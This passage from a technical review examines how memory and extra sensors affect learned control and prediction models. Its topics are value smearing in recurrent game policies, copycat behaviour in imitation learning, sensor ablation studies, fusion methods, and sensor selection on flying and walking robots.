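The third measure, Recall Density, shows which past images affect a decision. Most of the policies estimate a Q-value for each action, which is the future return they expect after taking it. For each past image, the researchers calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the current Q-values, then add up the absolute sizes of these effects. If gₜ is the total for image t, that image's share is

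gₜ / (g₀ + g₁ + … + gₙ)

where n is the current step. The Recall Density is this share averaged over many episodes, with time measured as a fraction of each episode.

Suppose an episode has four images with sensitivity totals of 1, 2, 1 and 4, and the fourth is the current image. Their shares are 12.5%, 25%, 12.5% and 50%, so half of the sensitivity is to earlier images. In a fully observed game, the correct Q-values depend only on the current image, so its share should be 100%.

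None of the trained networks came close to this. In every fully observed game, images from the first two thirds of the episode substantially affected the final Q-values. Wang and colleagues call this value smearing. It appeared with three training algorithms and, on CartPole, in an LRU that had to predict only the immediate reward. Unfinished training is an unlikely explanation, because training had levelled off for the LRU and the GRU, with little variation between seeds.

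When a linear filter reads a noisy sensor, spreading weight over past readings is the best choice, and these shares are the filter's geometrically decaying weights. In the games, it is a problem because the older images contain nothing useful that the current one lacks. Recall Density measures only the response to tiny changes, so it can't show the effect of a badly corrupted image.

### One noisy image

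Spreading weight over many images could have made the policies more robust, because each image would then matter less. To test this, the researchers added noise to one image in recorded episodes and tracked the Q-values afterwards. At each step they subtracted the average Q-value over all actions, since only the differences between actions affect which one is chosen.

In CartPole, a single noisy image could still change the LRU's chosen action 50 and 100 steps later. Similar tests also showed lasting effects in a GRU trained with PPO and a linear Transformer trained with DQN, a method that learns Q-values from stored experience.

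The content of a linear unit decays geometrically, so for a bad reading to still have an effect after 100 steps, some of the LRU's units must have had long retention, or later layers must have greatly amplified what was left.

Whether a bad reading's lasting effect is a defect depends on the version of CartPole. The partial version hides the cart and pole after the first image and shows only their speeds, so the policy has to add up the speeds to work out the positions. One wrong speed then shifts every later position estimate, even if the policy uses its memory correctly. In the full version, each new image shows the true position, so a lasting effect is a defect.

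### Shuffling the early images

The noise experiment does not show whether the error starts in the memory or in the image network, which turns each image into a list of numbers before the memory receives it. Noise that was absent from training may make the image network produce extreme numbers, in which case the memory may only be storing that network's mistake.

The researchers therefore left the images intact and shuffled the first few in each episode. The image network processes each image separately, so only the memory can respond to the new order. Shuffling still changed the later Q-values in BattleShip and MineSweeper, where the policy used an LRU.

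It also changed them in CartPole with a Transformer, which has no recurrent state to corrupt. A Transformer keeps past images in its window and uses their positions in the sequence, so both their content and their order can affect the current decision.

### What the game experiments leave open

These tests show that one bad image can change a decision much later, but they don't measure how much return the policy loses as a result. If the Q-values for left and right are 5.0 and 5.1, a shift of 0.2 in their difference can reverse the choice, even though the two actions may be almost equally good. Running the altered policies in live games would measure the loss.

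The cause of the average penalty is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues suggest value smearing as a possible cause but say it would be difficult to prove. Memory also adds parameters and makes training harder. In BattleShip and MineSweeper, adding memory layers beyond a certain point made the bias worse, which suggests that difficult training is part of the cause.

The researchers also didn't test whether training with noisy images would remove the lasting effects. Yeo's work with an LSTM suggests it might help, since a little training noise greatly reduced the network's response to a spike. However, the network took longer to recover when trained with more noise, so the error may be smaller but last longer.

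### Learning to repeat the last action

Memory can also cause harm when every sensor works perfectly. In imitation learning, a policy learns to predict an expert's recorded actions. Suppose a recorded driver brakes at a red light for 50 steps and then accelerates for 50. A policy that always repeats the previous action is right at 98 of the 99 steps after the first, but if it starts out braking in a real car, the car never moves.

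Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) called this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They argued that it arises when an expert's actions change slowly and the policy can work out the previous action from past observations. For example, a policy can tell from two successive images, but not from one, whether the car has moved.

The test used six simulated robots whose observations included joint positions but not speeds. One policy received only the current observation, and another also received the previous one. If a policy is copying itself, its next action should be easy to predict from its earlier actions. The actions of the policy with two observations were easy to predict on all six robots. On Walker2d, predicting the next action from the previous nine gave a mean squared error of 0.0247 for the expert and 0.0046 for the policy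 with two observations.

The table shows average rewards, including those for two attempts to prevent copying. One hid past observations at random during training. The other, adversarial training, penalised the network for keeping information about the previous action that it didn't need to predict the next one.

| Robot | Current only | Current and previous | Past hidden at random | Adversarial training | Expert |
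|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 830 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 223 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 577 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −80 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 283 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 406 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

The extra observation still helped on five of the six robots because it revealed their speed, so copying removed only part of the benefit of memory.

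*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports direct evidence of copying in a simulated driving policy. The researchers took moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to keep driving, then replaced all six past images with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to have been standing still. The policy now chose to stop in 40.88% of cases, although the road ahead had not changed.

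### Newer evidence from driving and robots

Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, built a test in which a car has the same past but different destinations. They added new goals, such as turning left where the original driver went straight, to 3,888 recorded traffic scenes, which gave about 9,096 scenarios. An imitation planner that received one second of past movement reached the goal in 51% of the original scenes but 21% of the larger set.

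Copying may not be the only cause of this drop. The planner received a map and the recent movements of vehicles, but not the goal, so nothing in its input indicated that it should turn. When the researchers chose whichever of its six proposed paths ended nearest the goal, it succeeded in 31% of scenarios. They did not report results for this selection method on the original scenes, and the new goals may have been harder to reach.

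Real robots can perform worse with past images than without them. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on four tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers without reopening any. Their own method keeps only images of key events, such as the moment a drawer opens. The table shows success rates.

| Task | Current image | Regular past images | Key events |
|---|---|---|---|
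| Drawer search | 11.1% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Two scoops of marshmallows | 40.0% | 25.0% | 65.0% |
| Replacing a mug | 0.0% | 5.0% | 60.0% |
| Stacking puzzle | 6.5% | 21.0% | 56.0% |
| Average | 14.4% | 12.8% | 53.6% |

With regular past images, the robot sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows into the bowl when its gripper was empty. It was replaying a familiar sequence instead of responding to the current image.

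Mark and colleagues trace the problem to the number of possible histories. If a grasp can succeed or fail at each of ten moments, there are 1,024 possible sequences, and skilled operators' demonstrations contain very few of them. In a simulated task, the researchers also trained the policy to report how many buttons it had pressed. Its reports became more accurate on the expert's recordings, but in its own attempts, where the histories were unfamiliar, their accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

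More data may solve much of this. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained nearly 200 policies and found that long windows were less fragile than earlier studies had suggested. The performance losses shrank as the number of demonstrations grew, and depended on how the network combined past images. In one task, the policy had to push a block to the centre of a table and then back to where it started. Long-window policies that failed usually had trouble with the pushing rather than with remembering where the block had started. Those that managed the pushing usually returned the block to the correct side.

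Mark and colleagues also found that regular past images worked as well as key events on the mug task once there were enough demonstrations. *Workspace Models* (2026) points out that robot data are typically too scarce for this approach.

### Shorter memories and resets

The simplest remedy is a shorter window, which limits how long a bad reading can directly affect the model. But a shorter window also removes information that some tasks require. For example, a robot can't return a block to its starting side if the window no longer includes the start.

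Wang and colleagues tested smaller recurrent memories. Fewer layers could reduce the penalty in fully observed games, but a smaller state tended to widen the gap between the full and partial versions. They did not measure whether a smaller memory also recovers faster from a noisy image.

Another option is to reset the hidden state after a bad reading, but this also erases everything useful in it. In the air-hockey study, the teacher lost almost half its saves when the state was reset just as the puck disappeared.

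Filtering theory shows when a reset does more good than harm. The random-walk filter with q = 0.01 and r = 1 normally has an error variance of 0.095. If it restarts after a bad reading, its error variance is 1 at the next reading and still 0.13 at the tenth. Over the whole recovery, the reset reduces the total squared error only if the bad reading was off by more than about seven times the typical sensor noise, or about 74 mg/dL for a glucose monitor with a typical error of 10 mg/dL. In a trained network that amplifies errors, a reset could help after a smaller error. If the program detects the bad reading before using it, skipping that reading adds much less error than a reset.

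### Changing how the policy learns from the past

Hiding past observations at random during training makes a policy rely more on the current one, but it can also hide information that the policy needs. In the 2020 robot tests, the method lowered the reward on five of the six robots. In Chuang and colleagues' tests in dense simulated traffic in the training town, it raised the number of successful drives only from 34.1 to 35.6.

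Agarwal and colleagues instead vary the length of the window during training. In one version, 80% of training steps use the full window and the rest use shorter ones. With half the usual number of demonstrations, policies trained this way succeeded 1.25 to 2 times as often as the best ordinary long-window policy, depending on the task. The best schedule depends on how much data is available.

Other methods are designed to remove only the information that makes copying easy. The adversarial method worked well with joint positions but scored below ordinary training with images. Chuang and colleagues trained a memory module to predict how the expert's action changes, so that repeating the previous action is no longer a useful shortcut. This raised the number of successful drives in dense traffic from 34.1 to 52.0. The module could not drive by itself because it discarded too much information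 about the current scene.

Keeping only key events requires a system that recognises them. Mark and colleagues used a large vision-language model that took three to five seconds to respond, which was too slow for some decisions in the mug task. The model also sometimes counted an empty scoop as a successful one, so the robot stopped too early. A single false detection like this corrupts memory too, because it gives the policy a wrong record of what it has done.

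A policy can also learn from corrections to its own mistakes, as in the air-hockey study. With 1,000 expert corrections, Wen and colleagues raised the reward on Walker2d to 2,170, close to the expert's 2,428. This requires an expert to be available during training. Zhou, Shi and Li used reinforcement learning instead, which raised their planner's success on the larger set of goals from 31% to 50%. But the car also collided in 22% of scenarios, up from 16%, and left the road in 27%, up from 9%.

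### Repairing a policy while it runs

*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026) describes several recurrent policies that keep learning after deployment. Each receives a different random part of the observation. At every step, the system combines their proposed actions using weights based on the Kalman gain, then trains each policy towards the combined action.

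On simulated walking robots, a group of policies with different inputs hidden from each regained nearly all of its original performance after a sudden change in the sensors. When every policy received the full observation, the group's performance collapsed and did not recover. Hiding inputs was essential, probably because it left some policies less affected by the fault.

The method has to run and update several policy networks at once. It could also fail if a fault affects most of them, because their combined action would then train the healthy ones to make the same mistake. The experiment tested a lasting change in the sensors, so it does not show whether updating the weights would help after one bad reading. The sensor would be working again before the weights had adapted.

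## Experiments that add or remove sensors

Researchers can test whether a sensor is worth having by training one model with it and another without it, then comparing the two on new data. Switching off a sensor in a trained model, as Gupta did in the tokamak tests, is a different test, because a trained model may depend heavily on a sensor that it could have learned to do without.

### Why fewer sensors can give a better score

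Leaving out a sensor can raise a model's score for three reasons:

- Less noise: the sensor's errors no longer affect the output.
- Fewer weights to learn: the model can estimate the remaining weights more accurately from the same examples.
- Selection on the test data: the researchers tried several sets of sensors and reported the one with the best test score.

Removing a sensor can make a model more accurate on new data by reducing the noise in its inputs or the number of weights. But if researchers use the test data to choose which sensors to keep, the reported score can rise even when removing a sensor made no difference. Suppose 20 sets of sensors are equally good, but chance moves each test score up or down by about 1 percentage point, independently of the others. The best score of the 20 will then be about 1.9 points too high on average. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the sensors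 on one set of data and scoring the model on another.

Training on more examples helps to distinguish the other two causes. It reduces the error from learning more weights, but it can't improve a plain average of a good sensor and a bad one.

All three causes could have contributed to a large gain in *High Temporal Resolution Rainfall Runoff Modelling Using Long-Short-Term-Memory (LSTM) Networks* (2020), which used ten years of data to train an LSTM to predict a river's flow every 15 minutes. With all 153 rain gauges, the LSTM had a Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (the same formula as R²) of 0.666 on test data. With a selected subset of the gauges, it scored 0.942, so the squared error fell from 33% of the variance to 6%.

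The researchers selected the gauges by how well the model performed. If they measured this on the test data, some of the gain comes from selection. There are about 10⁴⁶ possible subsets of 153 gauges, so a search has many chances to find one that happens to suit a particular test period. But part of the gain may well be real, because a smaller input means fewer weights and neighbouring gauges record much of the same rain.

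### Truck sensors that added nothing

In *When More Modalities Hurt*, a network predicts which of five engine systems is at fault in a truck. It can use a technician's written complaint, a summary of the truck's sensor data, and fault codes, which the truck's computers record when a measurement crosses a threshold. The researchers trained the network on four fifths of their 885 cases, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every case had been used for testing.

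The table shows the accuracy of each combination with and without the sensor data. For the last row, the researchers randomly hid whole sources during training.

| Other sources | Without sensors | With sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 65.3% | 64.4% |
| Fault codes | 58.0% | 57.7% |
| Text and fault codes | 67.9% | 67.2% |
| Text and fault codes, with sources hidden in training | 68.8% | 67.9% |

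Sensor data lowered accuracy in all four comparisons, but never by more than 0.9 points, or eight trucks. Scores usually varied by more than this between test groups. The four comparisons also use the same trucks, so they are not independent. The results suggest the sensor data added nothing useful, but they don't establish that it did harm.

Using all three sources was still better than using text alone because the fault codes helped, most of all with fuel-system faults. The text-only network recognised 9 of 60 fuel-system faults (15%), while the best network with fault codes recognised 23 (38%). On electronic faults, that network's accuracy was 6 points lower than the text-only network's.

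In each training batch, the researchers hid each source with a probability of 20%, always leaving at least one, so the network trained on all three together in only about half of the batches. Most of the improvement came from the fault codes, which raised accuracy by 2.6 points over text alone. Hiding sources added another 0.9 points, though the researchers conclude that it is what made combining sources work. Even the total gain of 3.5 points was not statistically significant. If there were no real difference, chance would produce one at least this large about a fifth of the time.

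Hiding sources did not reduce accuracy when all sources were present, whereas hiding channels did in Brandt and colleagues' heart-rate test. Hiding sources should also let the network work when a truck has no sensor data or fault codes, but the researchers report no test of this.

The sensors may have added little because more than 80% of their values were missing and the network reduced 525 groups of measurements to five numbers before combining them with the other sources. The network also used the latest readout from before the complaint, which may date from an earlier workshop visit. A network that kept more detail, or received newer data, might benefit from the same sensors.

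The sensor-only network had probably learned to guess the most common fault most of the time. It identified 93% of faults in the air intake and exhaust, compared with 80% for text. This makes the sensors look much better than they were, because 367 of the 885 cases were faults of this type, and a network that always gave this answer would identify all of them. The sensor-only network was right in 47.0% of all cases, which implies that it was right in only about 14% of the remaining cases.

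### Too many electrodes

In the truck study, noise and the number of weights changed together. Carzaniga, Hersche and colleagues kept the weights the same in *A Foundation Model with Multi-Variate Parallel Attention to Generate Neuronal Activity* (2025). Their Transformer detects epileptic seizures from electrodes inside the skull and accepts any number of channels. They trained it on 18 patients, tested it on 50 others, and measured its agreement with a neurologist by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

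In the main tests, a fixed rule chose 32 channels for each patient using the signal's variance and its kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur. The small version of the model had an average kappa of 0.57 with these channels. The researchers also picked up to 50 channels by eye, though not as clinical experts, and kappa with those channels was 0.54. Kappa was also below 0.57 when the model received every channel.

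The model had the same weights each time, so it did not have fewer to learn when it received fewer channels. The rule also used only the signals, not the seizure times. Noise is therefore the most likely explanation, and Carzaniga and colleagues give the same one.

The noise may affect the model's output because the model averages its internal results over all channels before deciding whether there is a seizure. If eight electrodes pick up the seizure, they make up a quarter of an average over 32 channels but only a tenth of an average over 80. The model's attention layers could partly compensate, but the final average still gives good and bad sensors equal weight.

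The best choice of channels also varied between patients. With manual selection instead of the fixed rule, one patient's kappa fell from 0.90 to 0, while another's rose from 0.28 to 0.61. So a rule that works better on average can still remove channels needed to detect a particular patient's seizures.

### Extra sources that improved predictions

Several estimates of the same quantity can be more useful than the best one alone. In 2021, Kratzert and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict river flow from every combination of three weather datasets. Using more than one dataset improved the forecasts, and using all three worked best, with a median Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.821 across 531 catchments. *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025) describes their method and calls their result the best reported on a widely used collection of river catchments.

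A conventional model of rainfall and soil moisture scored 0.705. The difference between this score and the LSTMs' score overstates the benefit of the extra weather data, because it also includes the benefits of using an LSTM and of averaging ten LSTMs trained from different starting weights.

Three overlapping datasets helped here, although 153 rain gauges did worse than a subset of those gauges. Three datasets add far fewer inputs, and therefore fewer weights. If their errors differ, the LSTM can also average some of them away or learn which dataset is more reliable under which conditions. *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin using Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2026), a study of a river basin in southern Africa, cites the 2021 work for the potential benefit of combining two rainfall datasets, CHIRPS and ERA5-Land.

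*SigmaMedStat* (Ramachandran, 2026) varied both the number of sensors and the use of time in distinguishing real heart alarms from false ones in intensive care. It used the last minute of data before each of 498 alarms. Each recording had four channels: two electrical measurements of the heart, a pulse signal from a light sensor, and breathing. Ramachandran divided the minute into segments, converted each segment into images of the frequencies present over time, and passed features from these images to an LSTM.

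The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network ranks a random real alarm above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Channels | Segments | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.706 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.783 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.791 |
| 4 | 1, without an LSTM | 0.778 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.756 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.798 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.811 |

Adding the second heart channel clearly helped. The benefit of the pulse and breathing channels is much less certain, because they raised the AUC by only 0.008, and the score for the same setup, with four channels and six segments, differed by 0.020 between the two sets of runs.

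For the same reason, two segments could have scored lower than one by chance. Ramachandran suggests that two long segments lose detail within each half of the minute without showing enough change between the halves. Six segments scored 0.033 higher than one, which is stronger evidence that dividing the recording helped.

The paper's main comparison shows a much larger benefit from segments. A network with six segments scores 0.822, while one that reads the whole minute at once scores 0.641. But another network without segments scores 0.778 in the table, so most of that difference must have another cause.

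Even the smaller benefit may not come entirely from memory. Each image is 64 pixels wide, so when one image covers the whole minute, each pixel covers nearly one second, about the length of a heartbeat. With six segments, each pixel covers only about 0.16 seconds, so the network receives more detail as well as a sequence. Averaging the features from the six segments without an LSTM would separate the two effects.

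A plain average can also work well if the sensors are similarly reliable. Chandankar and Burchard (2025), in *Sensor-Specific Transformer (PatchTST) Ensembles with Test-Matched Augmentation*, used smartwatches on both wrists and both ankles to recognise workout exercises. They trained separate networks for each position and averaged the networks' predicted probabilities. This raised F1 by 0.7 points over the best single position, and leaving out the left ankle then lowered it by only 0.6 points.

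All four watches were the same model, so probably no position was far noisier than the others. But the gain is small, and some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. In a table on training with added noise, the scores rise by 7.4 points but the listed gain is 1.6.

### The same radar with different fusion methods

Whether a sensor helps can depend on how the model combines it with the others. In *HRFuser*, Brödermann, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022) added radar and lidar to a camera in two networks that detect cars, pedestrians and other objects on the road. One network joined all the inputs at the start. The other, also called HRFuser, processed each sensor's input separately and used attention to select which radar and lidar features to add to the camera features.

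The table shows average precision, the detection score used in the AVOD tests.

| Sensors | Inputs joined | HRFuser |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| Camera and radar | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| Camera and lidar | 28.2 | 31.2 |
| Camera, radar and lidar | 27.7 | 31.5 |

Adding radar lowered the score by 0.8 points with a simpler network that joined the inputs, but raised it by 1.4 points with HRFuser. The radar data therefore contained useful information that the simpler network could not use. If the researchers had tested only that network, they might have wrongly concluded that radar was too noisy to be worth adding.

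HRFuser's advantage seems to have come less from attention than from the rest of its design, which processes each sensor separately and combines their features repeatedly at several levels of detail. A version that processed the sensors separately but added their features instead of using attention scored 30.8 with all three sensors, 3.1 points above the network with joined inputs. The full HRFuser beat that network by 3.8 points.

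Brödermann and colleagues also tested HRFuser in bad weather after training it only on clear days. In these tests the car had a fourth sensor, a gated camera, which uses infrared flashes and works fairly well in fog. The table gives the scores for detecting cars at the middle of three difficulty levels, with and without lidar.

| Weather | Camera, radar and gated camera | With lidar added |
|---|---|---|
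| Clear | 85.1 | 87.1 |
| Light fog | 88.4 | 89.3 |
| Dense fog | 80.9 | 80.3 |
| Snow or rain | 80.3 | 85.4 |

Lidar slightly lowered the score in dense fog but raised it in all other conditions. Its laser light has to pass through the fog twice, on the way to an object and on the way back. Removing the lidar would avoid the small loss in dense fog but cause a much larger one in snow and rain. Lowering its influence only in dense fog would be better, but HRFuser could not learn to do this because its training data contained no fog. In the radar tests, by contrast, the noise was present during training.

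A model can also estimate how uncertain it is about each detection. In *Informative Data Selection with Uncertainty for Multi-modal Object Detection*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) ran separate detectors on camera images and lidar data. When the detectors proposed overlapping boxes around an object, the system used the estimated uncertainties to decide which to keep.

On clean data, the camera-lidar combination scored 0.36 points below the lidar detector alone. When the researchers corrupted one sensor at a time, the combination averaged 34.20 points above the lidar detector and 51.61 above the camera detector. A designer who looked only at the clean result would leave out the camera and lose its backup when the lidar fails.

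### When one channel helps to forecast another

In forecasting, an extra channel has to carry information about the future. If the readings from two gauges at the same place on a river rise and fall together, the second gauge can help average out noise, but it gives no earlier warning of a flood. A gauge several hours upstream does, provided that the model retains that gauge's past readings for long enough.

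*MixBench-TS* (Abdelmalak, Putzke and colleagues, 2026) examines how often relationships between channels help forecasting. It compares two versions of a forecasting network called TSMixer, one that mixes information across channels and one that forecasts each channel from its own past. Both use a window of past readings, so the comparison changes the use of other channels without removing memory.

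Mixing channels increased the mean squared error on each of ten standard forecasting datasets, by 1.0% to 14.9%. On six simulated chaotic systems, whose equations link the variables, it always reduced the error, by a median of 4.6%.

The researchers also calculated the share of channel pairs that were more strongly related with a time delay than at the same moment. The median was 23% in the standard datasets and 78% in the chaotic systems. Without useful delayed relationships, the extra mixing layers mainly add weights for the network to learn and make it more likely to fit coincidences in the training data.

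But a delayed relationship does not guarantee that mixing will help. In a standard dataset of electricity use, 61% of pairs had a stronger delayed relationship, yet mixing increased TSMixer's error by 5.1%. Such a relationship may be too weak to help, or may duplicate information in the channel's own past. The network may also fail to learn it.

Abdelmalak and colleagues then assembled ten other real datasets, including river flow, air quality and measurements from wearable devices. They kept only datasets on which mixing had reduced TSMixer's test error. The median reduction in error was 1.7%, and the largest was 11.1%, on data from the Danube region of Bavaria. Because of how the datasets were chosen, the median doesn't show how much mixing would help on a new one.

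Other evidence suggests that the new datasets differ from the standard ones. The measure of delayed relationships was not used to select them, but its median was 55.5%, more than twice that of the standard datasets. The researchers also tuned six forecasting models. Those that mix channels had the lowest squared error on seven of the ten new datasets and on none of the standard ones.

TSMixer had the lowest error on some of those seven, partly as a result of the selection. If both versions of TSMixer were excluded, models that mix channels would have had the lowest error on five of the ten. That is a smaller advantage, but still clearly different from the standard datasets, where these models never had the lowest error.

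### Letting sensors correct one another

Valencia, Balasooriya and colleagues (2025), in *OmniField*, designed a method that exchanges information between sensors several times before making a prediction. They call it iterative cross-modal refinement. It works as follows:

1. A separate network processes each kind of measurement, such as temperature or wind.
2. A joint network combines the results and averages them into a short summary.
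3. The model adds this summary to the features from each kind of measurement and combines them again.
4. It repeats the exchange, then makes its prediction.

A pattern in the wind data can therefore affect how the model processes the temperature data, and the revised temperature features can then affect how it processes the wind data.

The researchers tested this on simulated weather, with each of the three kinds of measurement available at only 432 of 21,600 locations. With repeated exchange, forecasts up to six hours ahead had a typical temperature error of 1.07 degrees. Combining the measurements only once increased the error to 1.56 degrees. Using only the 108 locations that had all three kinds of measurement, which meant discarding three quarters of the readings, increased it to 1.93 degrees.

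More sensors also helped in forecasts based on real air-pollution data from the United States. The researchers forecast ozone and fine particles using data on two, four and then six pollutants. For most of the methods they compared, the error fell each time they added pollutants.

Valencia and colleagues also report that their method is robust to noisy sensors, but this result covers only noise in the training data. They added strong noise to one or two of the three kinds of measurement during training, then tested the models on clean data. As the training noise increased, the error stayed almost unchanged with repeated exchange but grew when the measurements were combined only once. The method can therefore learn well from noisy data, but the test doesn't show whether a trained model would detect a sensor that becomes noisy later.

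The model also receives measurements from only one time, so it has no memory and can't compare a sensor with its own past.

### Using past readings to judge a sensor

When two sensors disagree, the current readings alone don't show which one is wrong. Past readings can help. Suppose three sensors measure the same changing quantity, with independent errors that average zero. Let D(A,B) be the average squared difference between sensors A and B over a recent window. The true quantity cancels out of each difference, so D(A,B) is an estimate of the sum of the two noise variances. Solving for sensor A gives

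variance of A = [D(A,B) + D(A,C) − D(B,C)] / 2

For example, if D(A,B) and D(B,C) are both 10 and D(A,C) is 2, sensors A and C each have a noise variance of 1, and B has a variance of 9. The program can use these estimates for inverse-variance weighting.

This also requires choosing a memory length. If the errors are Gaussian and independent over time, an average squared difference over ten readings is typically off by about 45%. Over a hundred readings, this falls to about 14%, but the program takes longer to detect a sensor failure. Shared errors can make sensors look more reliable than they are, because the difference between A and C stays small if they drift together.

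With only two sensors, the program can use its own forecast as a third reading. Suppose two glucose monitors read 100 and 130 mg/dL, and a filter that has tracked the wearer's glucose all night forecasts 102. The second monitor is then more likely to be wrong. But if that monitor has been too high for hours and the filter has been using its readings, the forecast may be wrong too.

### Choosing sensors on a flying robot

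In *To Fuse or Not to Fuse*, Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues (2023) applied these ideas to flying robots that inspect buildings and bridges. A robot close to a wall can lose its satellite signal or have too little in view for its cameras to track. If the robot always used every sensor, one failed sensor could make its position estimate inaccurate.

The system converts each sensor's data into an estimate of the robot's velocity. For each pair of sensors, it then calculates how much the distributions of their estimates over the last second differ. If one sensor fails, its estimates differ from those of all the others, which stay similar to one another. The system uses one sensor from the pair with the smallest difference, together with a motion sensor that measures acceleration and rotation.

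Using only one of the two means the system can't average their noise, but it also keeps a failed sensor from gradually affecting the estimate. If only two sensors are left and they disagree, the system compares each one with its recent estimate of the robot's motion. The sensor in use should stay consistent with that estimate if it is healthy, but if it is faulty, both sensors should soon become inconsistent with the estimate.

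The researchers tried four ways of measuring disagreement. Correlation could not distinguish a moderately noisy sensor from one that had failed completely, because it was about as bad in both cases. An average of absolute differences could, but they chose the Cramér-von Mises distance, which compares the full distributions and responded faster.

In an indoor test, the researchers compared the robot's estimated position with a precise motion-capture system. They interrupted some sensor signals and added noise or drift to others. Selecting sensors gave much lower errors than combining them all, even though the researchers gave the combined method the true alignment between two coordinate systems. Both methods did poorly when the noise first appeared. The selective method recovered, but the combined estimate drifted far from the true position.

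The outdoor results are less conclusive because the researchers had no true positions for comparison. In one flight, a robot passed through a window of a partly destroyed building and lost its precise satellite positioning. The system detected this and switched to the camera. After the robot left the building and the satellite signal returned, the system used the signal only briefly, then went back to the camera because a temporary disagreement had exceeded the limit.

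That limit, 0.1 metres per second, strongly affects the results. If it's too high, the system reacts slowly to a fault. If it's too low, the system can keep switching between a good sensor and a bad one, which makes its estimate too noisy to show which sensor is right. For a flight under a bridge, the researchers raised the limit to 0.3 because vibration made the motion sensor very noisy. They chose this value for data they had already collected, so it might not work as well on a new flight.

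### A walking robot that learns when to distrust its map

A recurrent network can learn from experience how much to rely on a sensor, instead of using a fixed limit. Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) used this approach in *Learning Robust Perceptive Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots in the Wild*. Their four-legged robot uses cameras or lidar to map the height of the ground around its feet, so it can prepare for a step before touching it. But tall grass or soft snow can look like solid ground. The robot also senses its joints and body movement, which show what happened when a foot came down.

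A GRU combines both kinds of information over time. The network uses the GRU's state to calculate a gate that controls how much map information reaches the policy. If the map shows firm ground but the robot's feet keep sinking, the state can store this and the gate can reduce the map's influence for the next steps. Several steps that contradict the map are much stronger evidence against it than one leg reading, which might only reflect a stone or a slip.

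The researchers first trained a teacher policy in simulation with accurate information about the terrain. They then trained the recurrent policy to copy the teacher's actions while receiving maps with random errors and shifts. The recurrent policy also had to reconstruct the true terrain, which directly trained it to detect when the map was wrong.

The robot was tested outdoors in several seasons, and it completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in the time recommended for people. The hike can't show how much the gate contributed, because the robot also had a well-trained walking policy. The gate learned from simulated map errors, so the robot could still rely on a map with kinds of errors that the simulation did not include.
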